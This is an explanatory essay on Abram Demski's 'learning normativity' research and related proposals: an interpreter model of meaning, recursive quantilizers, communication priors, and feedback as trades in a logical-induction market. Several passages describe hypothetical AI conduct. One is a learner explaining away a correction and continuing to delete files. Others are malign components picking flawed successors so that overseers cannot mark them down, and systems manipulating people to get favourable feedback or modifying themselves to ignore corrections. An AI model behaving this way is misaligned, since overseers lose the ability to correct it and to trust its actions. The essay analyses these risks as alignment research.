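The interpreter needs to be able to conclude that an observation means nothing, since much of what it observes isn't speech. But the scoring rule favours this conclusion too much. In the weather example, a third hypothesis could be that both of the speaker's remarks are noise. It would always score 1, the highest possible score, because a speaker who has said nothing cannot have said anything false about their own meaning. Even if it started with only 10 per cent of the weight, it would have the largest share after two rounds.

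| | A | B | Both remarks mean nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After one round | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| After three rounds | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Its growth then slows, because the more the interpreter believes that the remarks are noise, the less A and B are penalized for conflicting with them. But their scores remain below 1, so the noise hypothesis eventually dominates.

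The designer could give this hypothesis no initial weight, but other hypotheses would score equally well. For example, the hypothesis that both remarks are about a football match also scores 1, because it implies that the speaker has made no claims about their own meaning. To exclude every such hypothesis, the designer would already need to know a good deal about the language.

Speakers can try to show that their remarks aren't noise by explaining what they mean. Suppose someone says "It's cold" and then "By that I meant that it's cold", and the interpreter considers only two hypotheses, that both remarks mean what they appear to mean or that both are noise. The noise hypothesis now loses points, because if the explanation means anything, it contradicts the idea that the earlier remark meant nothing. Each hypothesis's score equals the weight the interpreter already gives it, so whichever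 starts with more weight wins. An interpreter that starts 60 per cent sure that the remarks are meaningful will become certain of it, while one that starts 40 per cent sure will become certain that they are noise and will dismiss the explanation as more noise.

Another remedy is for the learner to assume from the start that somebody is trying to communicate. A commenter under *Learning Normativity* had proposed this as a "communication prior". The learner assumes that the sender chose the message that would make it believe the intended meaning as strongly as possible, and infers the meaning from that choice. The commenter compared this to Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words at once. "Blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire", or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so "sapphire" is the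 better guess. This assumption makes the noise hypothesis unlikely, since a sender has no reason to choose a message that conveys nothing.

Demski agreed that a system has to recognise attempts to communicate, but he thought this was the wrong place to start, because a system built around one model of communication would be unable to get beyond it. He preferred to design a system that can learn at every level and then teach it about communication. The commenter largely accepted the criticism and said there was essentially no theory of how a system would move past its first model. But the 2021 model assumes less about communication, which is part of its problem. Its score does not depend on when people say things. If the speaker made the weather remark almost only on wet days, that would be good evidence for "It's raining" and against noise, but the score would not change.

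### Weak claims and charity

The same feature of the score rewards readings on which the speaker says very little. The score measures how likely the speaker's claims about their own words are to be true, and adds nothing for being informative. A vague claim therefore tends to score higher than a precise one, because it is true in more circumstances. Suppose the interpreter is almost certain of B, and someone proposes a variant that replaces "My reports are right 60% of the time" with the truism "My reports are right or wrong". B scores 0.374 and the variant scores 0.611, so the interpreter moves towards the variant.

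The rule also favors odder readings. The interpreter thinks it is probably not raining, so a speaker who says "It's raining" is probably mistaken. A variant of B on which the speaker adds "My reports are always wrong" scores 0.479, which also beats B. The rule counts this as an improvement because the speaker now describes their own reliability more accurately, but few people would think it a better account of what someone meant.

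The philosopher Donald Davidson used a related idea, the principle of charity, to explain how someone could interpret an unknown language. An interpreter can't discover what speakers believe without knowing what their words mean, or what their words mean without knowing what they believe. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume speakers are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and look for meanings that make them so. The 2021 model applies charity only to what speakers say about their own meaning. In the weather example the difference is small, because a claim to be always right makes the score depend on the weather too.

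Davidson's interpreter, however, also observes which sentences people accept as true and in what circumstances, and has to account for the pattern. If people accept a sentence when it rains and reject it when it is dry, the reading "It's raining" fits the pattern. A truism does not, because people would accept it in any weather, and reading the sentence as noise does not fit either. A version of the 2021 model that also scored hypotheses on this pattern would be much harder to satisfy with empty readings, although it would have to assume some connection between what people mean and when they speak.

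### The post's own assessment

The post compares the model with the criteria that Demski had listed in *Recursive Quantilizers II* and judges that it meets most of them.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain feedback | Achieved | Speakers can give feedback in any form that the interpreter's language allows |
| Robust listening | Questionable | It works only if the starting weights are good enough |
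| Freedom to reinterpret feedback | Achieved | None |
| No perfect loss function | Achieved | The score depends on what the speaker says about meaning, which is itself in question |
| Learning at all levels, and sharing between them | Arguably achieved | The interpreter's language can presumably describe the levels, singly or in general |
| Whole-process feedback | Achieved | The language expresses everything the interpreter thinks, so people can comment on all of it |
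| Generalising from feedback on reasoning | Achieved | The speaker has to ask for it |

The post also says the model clearly allows for superhuman performance and makes progress on preserving the meaning of feedback when the interpreter changes its ontology.

"Questionable" seems right for robust listening, and perhaps generous. An interpreter that has become certain a speaker's words are noise will ignore any correction the speaker offers, which the criterion is supposed to prevent. Demski's second quantilizer design had a partial safeguard against this. Its first round applied human feedback literally, and only later rounds could reinterpret it, so people could always add feedback that had some effect. The 2021 model has no literal meaning to fall back on, as the post acknowledges. It has only the starting weights, which the interpreter narrows down.

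The verdict on whole-process feedback is harder to accept. A speaker can say "You are reasoning badly about this", and the interpreter can learn what the sentence means, but the model does not describe how the interpreter would then change its reasoning. The epistemology module forms its beliefs separately, and the rule does not make it act on a criticism that the interpreter has understood.

The update rule itself is also fixed. In a comment on Demski's *Normativity*, Bunthut had observed that a system which searches for a fixed point needs some assumptions to search within, and can't change its mind about those. Demski replied that fixed assumptions can still restrict very little, just as a computer's unchanging hardware puts few limits on the programs people can run. He wanted something between hardware and Solomonoff induction, which can learn a great many programs but can never decide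 that Bayes' rule is a bad way to choose among them. The 2021 rule is more restrictive than computer hardware, since it determines what counts as a good interpretation. The post's answer is that speakers could eventually correct the theory of meaning too, but they would have to do it in words that the interpreter first understands through the original rule.

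## How far a learner may reinterpret what it is told

Suppose someone tells an AI system clearing out a shared drive to stop deleting the old reports. A learner that takes feedback literally will stop. One that tries to work out what people mean might discover that the person thought these were the only copies, and would be happy for it to continue if they knew about the backups. But it could also reach that conclusion when there are no backups, and keep deleting. Demski acknowledged in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that a learner free to adopt any model of what feedback means can ignore anything, and he hoped to keep that freedom while avoiding this result.

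### Literal feedback first, interpretation later

Demski's designs use quantilizers, which choose a good action but not necessarily the highest-rated one. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports. Designers start with a "safe distribution", a range of possible actions weighted so that disastrous ones are very unlikely. They might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a value function, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random.

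Suppose that one action in 10,000 drawn from the safe distribution would be catastrophic, and that the quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent as rated by its value function. Even if the value function wrongly rates every catastrophic action highly, those actions make up at most 1 per cent of the ones the quantilizer picks from, since 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. In general, if the safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, its risk is at most c/q. A system that always takes the top-rated action has no such limit, because that action may be catastrophic.

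In the design Demski published in *Learning Normativity*, other quantilizers choose each quantilizer's value function, safe distribution and q, still others choose the settings of those quantilizers, and so on. Each choice produces a bundle containing an answer and a full set of these settings, so every level uses the same kind of object. The process repeats until another round no longer changes the mix of bundles. People teach the system by raising or lowering the probability of bundles.

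This design could not fully reinterpret feedback because people had to decide how each piece of feedback would change those probabilities, and that rule then stayed fixed. The system might learn that people often say "weird" when they mean "bad", but the probabilities would still respond to the word in the old way. The design also handled malign bundles in the starting mix poorly. Such a bundle could select innocent-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to mark down at the end. People could remove the bundle from the starting mix, but the system would learn nothing general from the removal because no earlier bundle had selected it.

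The December 2020 design selects whole question-answering systems. People can ask such a system for an answer, a way of scoring other systems, or a safe distribution of systems to choose from. In the first round, people supply the scoring method and the safe distribution. Their scoring method can be crude, turning explicit ratings into a number and ignoring written comments and context. The surviving systems then supply both for the next round. They can use comments and context, and may interpret some ratings non-literally. The design draws the scoring systems independently of the systems they score, so that no system scores itself.

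In the file example, the objection would be taken literally in the first round, so systems that delete the reports would lose. People could also mark down systems that fail to penalise such deletions in others, and systems that excuse that failure. Demski's conclusion that human feedback always has total control over the final result seems too strong. In this design, people control which systems do the reinterpreting, and a correction always has some effect, but perhaps not the one the person wanted. A system that left the reports alone in the first round may still decide later that the person was wrong about the backups.

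Even this depends on people giving all their feedback before the first round. In practice they would watch the intermediate systems and respond to problems, and those systems would already be interpreting the responses. Demski warned that a partly trained system could easily ignore feedback on important matters where it was confident that people were mistaken. He expected that people would often have to restart training with the new feedback included, at least early on. He would have preferred a way to train the system towards the result it would have reached with all the information from the start. Shah similarly worried that the first few pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets the rest and could lock in a policy of ignoring it.

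By the end of the post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point, because the safety argument covers one choice and his design makes many. If each round keeps the top 10 per cent of what the previous round produced, a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe could rise to 0.1 per cent after one round, 1 per cent after two and 100 per cent after four. Improvement between rounds might offset this. In a comment, Demski considered requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe. If the first round carried a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total would then never exceed 0.2 per cent. But the earlier systems would be estimating the risk, and one bad estimate could itself lead to catastrophe.

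He also doubted that anyone could construct the safe distribution. Copying a randomly chosen human action is usually harmless, but a randomly chosen judge may pick worse successors, and later steps may not correct the error. Systems that fit people's feedback well will be rare, so finding one requires strong selection, and many others may have coherent values that people would reject. If one candidate in a million fits the feedback and one in a thousand competently pursues something else, c/q is 1,000, and the limit offers no protection. Demski suggested sampling only small modifications of a system that people already trust. Even then, a system could keep its own values but propose different ones for its successor.

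### Assuming that someone is trying to communicate

John Wentworth, who had suggested the idea of a communication prior in a comment to Demski, soon developed it in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. There, the learner starts from what a message literally means and only then considers why the sender chose that message.

In Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages.

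| Message | Taken literally | If Alice chose it to help Bob |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, equally likely | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, equally likely | Square |

If Alice had meant the circle, she would have said "round", which is unambiguous, so "red" must mean the triangle. Neither message is true of the square, so the odd remark about the pipe must mean the square. Repeating the reasoning gives the same reading, so this reading is a fixed point.

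Wentworth notes that many other readings can satisfy the same condition, and even this small game has a bad one. Suppose Bob takes "red" to mean the circle, and takes the remark about the pipe to mean the triangle or the square with equal probability. If Alice knows this and has the triangle, she does best to mention the pipe, because "red" would make Bob guess the circle. Her choice then confirms Bob's reading. On average he guesses right only two times in three, but neither of them can raise that rate by changing strategy alone. Wentworth's procedure avoids this outcome because Bob begins with what the messages literally mean.

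For an AI system, the messages would include instructions, training data and the system's own source code. A system that treated its code as a message might notice a bug and do what the programmers had intended. Real people don't think through many layers of implication when they choose their words, so Wentworth would replace the perfectly rational Alice with a rough model of how people communicate. He says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment", but its advantage is that the code and the model of people only have to be close enough. Researchers could use small examples to study how close that is and which errors matter most. But if everything in the system is open to revision, no fixed part remains to correct it when its starting point is too far off.

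According to a comment under the post, apparently Demski's, his criticism of signalling accounts does not count against this use of them, because a system that is supposed to do what people mean should act on their hints as well as their literal words. His objection to building in one model of communication remains. He granted that a system that treated its source code as a message might revise that model too, but thought this would be very hard to achieve.

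Designers can at least give a system several models to choose from. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) describes an agent for Codenames, the word game that Wentworth used to explain his idea. The agent considers several models of how its teammate connects words and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about them as the teammate plays. It could learn that a particular teammate connects "blue" with sadness more readily than with the sky. But one of its models must contain roughly the right associations, so Demski's objection would apply to the set of models.

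### Words whose meaning comes later

The 2021 post proposes leaving the meaning of some words open until the learner knows more. It takes the idea of a promissory note from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reductive Reference* (2008), which asks how "snow is white" can be true if physical reality consists only of things like quarks. Nobody can specify which arrangements of quarks count as snow. People can usually tell snow from other things, though plastic snow sometimes fools them. They use the word believing that a simple boundary exists for science to find, so the word serves as a promissory note for that boundary. In a few cases science will never find one, because nothing in the world corresponds to the word.

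Promissory notes are a way to interpret people's words in a new ontology. Yudkowsky mentions the engineer Sadi Carnot, who formulated a forerunner of the second law of thermodynamics while believing that heat was a fluid. A physicist today can keep much of what Carnot said about engines by taking "heat" to mean whatever passes from hot things to cold things and makes gases expand.

The interpreter in the 2021 model could do something similar, because its existing language can describe statements made in a new one. Someone who doesn't think of numbers in terms of set theory can still say that "1+1=2" is a theorem of ZFC, a standard set of axioms for set theory. The interpreter can therefore consider whether a remark means something in the new ontology before adopting that ontology. It has a reason to do so because speakers also hint at what kind of ontology their words require and how to apply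 those words in it.

The proposal doesn't settle what to do when these hints conflict. Carnot might have said that by "heat" he meant a fluid. If the interpreter treats him as the authority on his own meaning, as the 2021 rule requires, then "heat" refers to nothing and his results about engines are lost. If it lets his other remarks outweigh the explanation, it has decided that he was wrong about what he meant. Physicists have good reasons to decide this about heat, but a learner could apply the same reasoning to someone who explains what they mean by "harm".

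Researchers usually worry that a machine will change its ontology for reasons of its own. The post argues that people also have reasons to want a new one, such as bringing new information to bear on their values, and that these reasons indicate when a change is needed. According to the post, this may not address every worry.

The post then treats "meaning" itself as a term whose correct theory can be found later. The post's scoring rule may be wrong in its details, since it gives every remark equal weight regardless of importance. But if speakers can say what a good theory of meaning would be like, the interpreter can look for one and use it to reinterpret everything they have said. On this view, the designers' theory only has to be good enough to lead the interpreter to the correct one.

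That is true of any theory that leads to the correct one, so the important question is how good the theory has to be. In the earlier example, an interpreter that started 40 per cent sure of the correct reading misread the speaker's explanation and was only 23 per cent sure after one round. If the speaker had given the explanation twice in that round, the interpreter would have been less than 6 per cent sure. A speaker who tried to explain a better theory of meaning would face the same problem.

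Jérémy made a related point about the agenda as a whole, arguing that a level that examines itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions and that nothing guarantees all such processes will reach the same conclusions. The 2021 post says that designers should look for a theory whose basin of attraction is large or easy to understand, but it doesn't estimate the size of its own theory's basin.

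### What has to stay fixed

Demski had aimed for something weaker. He was open to finding a secure foundation for reasoning, but in the meantime he wanted a formal theory that made weaker assumptions than usual and would be replaced if someone found a real foundation. An obvious objection is that a theory covering every level is just one more level, and may also be wrong. Demski answered with a comparison from mathematics. In a queue, there can be a next place even after infinitely many others (ω is followed by ω + 1). But adding one thing to an infinite collection doesn't change how many things it contains (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀). He wanted a level that resembled this unchanged total, one that also oversees itself and so has nothing above it. The comparison explains what he was looking for but doesn't show that such a level is possible.

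Bunthut objected that any such theory needs fixed assumptions, and also noted that if a system could revise everything, only the laws of physics would limit what it came to believe. Demski's reply compared the assumptions to a computer's unchanging hardware. Bunthut accepted part of this, since human neurons go on doing something like reinforcement learning whether or not the person thinks it valid. But people will eventually want AI systems to consider other hardware, partly because nobody fully trusts the hardware they have.

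Demski's comparison is less helpful for correction. A computer can run almost any program, but that doesn't help the person typing if the current program doesn't read keyboard input. Similarly, a learner that could in principle hold the right beliefs may still not respond to correction. Whether it does depends on where it starts and how it changes.

In a comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah suggested fixing some behaviour so that the system could not reinterpret it. The system could follow a simple, safe policy whenever it met a situation outside an approved list, and people could extend the list over time. If the list were too short, the system would fail at some tasks, and people would notice and could fix the problem. When a learner has explained away a correction, people may not notice. Shah's approach would make the system less useful, and somebody would still have to specify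 the safe policy and the list.

### Feedback as a trade in a market

Demski later added two posts, *Complete Feedback* (2024) and *Judgements* (2025), to *Pointing at Normativity*. Both replace quantilizers with mathematics drawn from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has proved. It works like a betting market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares that pay a dollar if a statement turns out to be true. The price of a share serves as the statement's probability, and traders who bet well gain money and influence.

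Demski calls feedback complete if the people training a system can add any trader they like to its market. Rewards alone cannot rule out the hypothesis that whatever people reward is good. To oppose it, the trainers could add a trader that works out what this hypothesis would buy and makes the opposite trades. Their feedback would then apply to how the system thinks as well as to what it concludes.

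This shifts the conflict to feedback that people have not yet given. The system accepts all past feedback but may or may not trust the feedback it expects. If it predicts that people will soon tell it that standing still is best, and trusts them, it will stand still immediately. People should train it not to trust feedback that it would obtain by manipulating them, so it needs some notion of legitimate feedback. Demski left open whether this training could prevent manipulation without also giving the system a reason to modify itself to ignore corrections it considers illegitimate. That would be very bad if it misjudged which ones were legitimate.

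The idea also requires people to express their wishes as traders, so whoever writes the traders must do much of the interpretation. When a reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed that the idea needed a better explanation. Another commenter doubted that such corrections would last, because a learning process that keeps making a system's beliefs more accurate may find a way around a less accurate belief that people insert.

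*Judgements* drops the strict division between predictions, which a learner makes, and evidence, which it has to accept. In a betting market, a judge who settles a bet is like a trader with unlimited money who will always pay the full dollar for a share in the true statement. Someone less certain could move the price less or spend less money moving it. For example, a trader who thinks a statement is at least 5 per cent likely could buy shares whenever the price falls below 5 cents. Demski calls all such interventions judgements. Each provides evidence about the others and can turn out to be wrong.

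The amount of money behind people's feedback would then determine how far the system could override them. Their judgements would always prevail if that money were unlimited, but otherwise richer traders who disagreed could outbid them. Demski thinks it is safe to give unlimited money only to traders that others cannot exploit. A trader that reports mathematical proofs qualifies, because it never retracts a report. But two traders with unlimited money are not safe together if they can disagree. People contradict one another and change their minds, so by this standard much of their feedback would need a limited budget, and the system could eventually override it.

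One commenter objected that proofs settle mathematical questions, whereas in philosophy the market can rely only on the intuitions people started with. Groups with different intuitions could therefore reach different conclusions even where a correct answer exists.

Demski's later work on how learners form concepts bears on promissory notes. *Condensation* (2025) reviews a theory by Sam Eisenstat, and *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) develops some of its ideas. Condensation saves space, as compression does, but it sorts information into separate pieces instead of mixing it together, so a learner can answer a typical question by looking at only a few pieces.

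A learner that changes its ontology can keep the meaning of a speaker's word only if it has, or can build, a concept that corresponds to the speaker's. *A summary of condensation* (2026) observes that how a learner divides the world into concepts often seems arbitrary, because it depends on the learner's prior assumptions and design details. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) builds on an "objectivity theorem" in Eisenstat's theory. If people and machines could be expected to form matching concepts, a learner could more easily work out what a correction refers to. It would still have to decide whether to follow a correction it thinks is mistaken.
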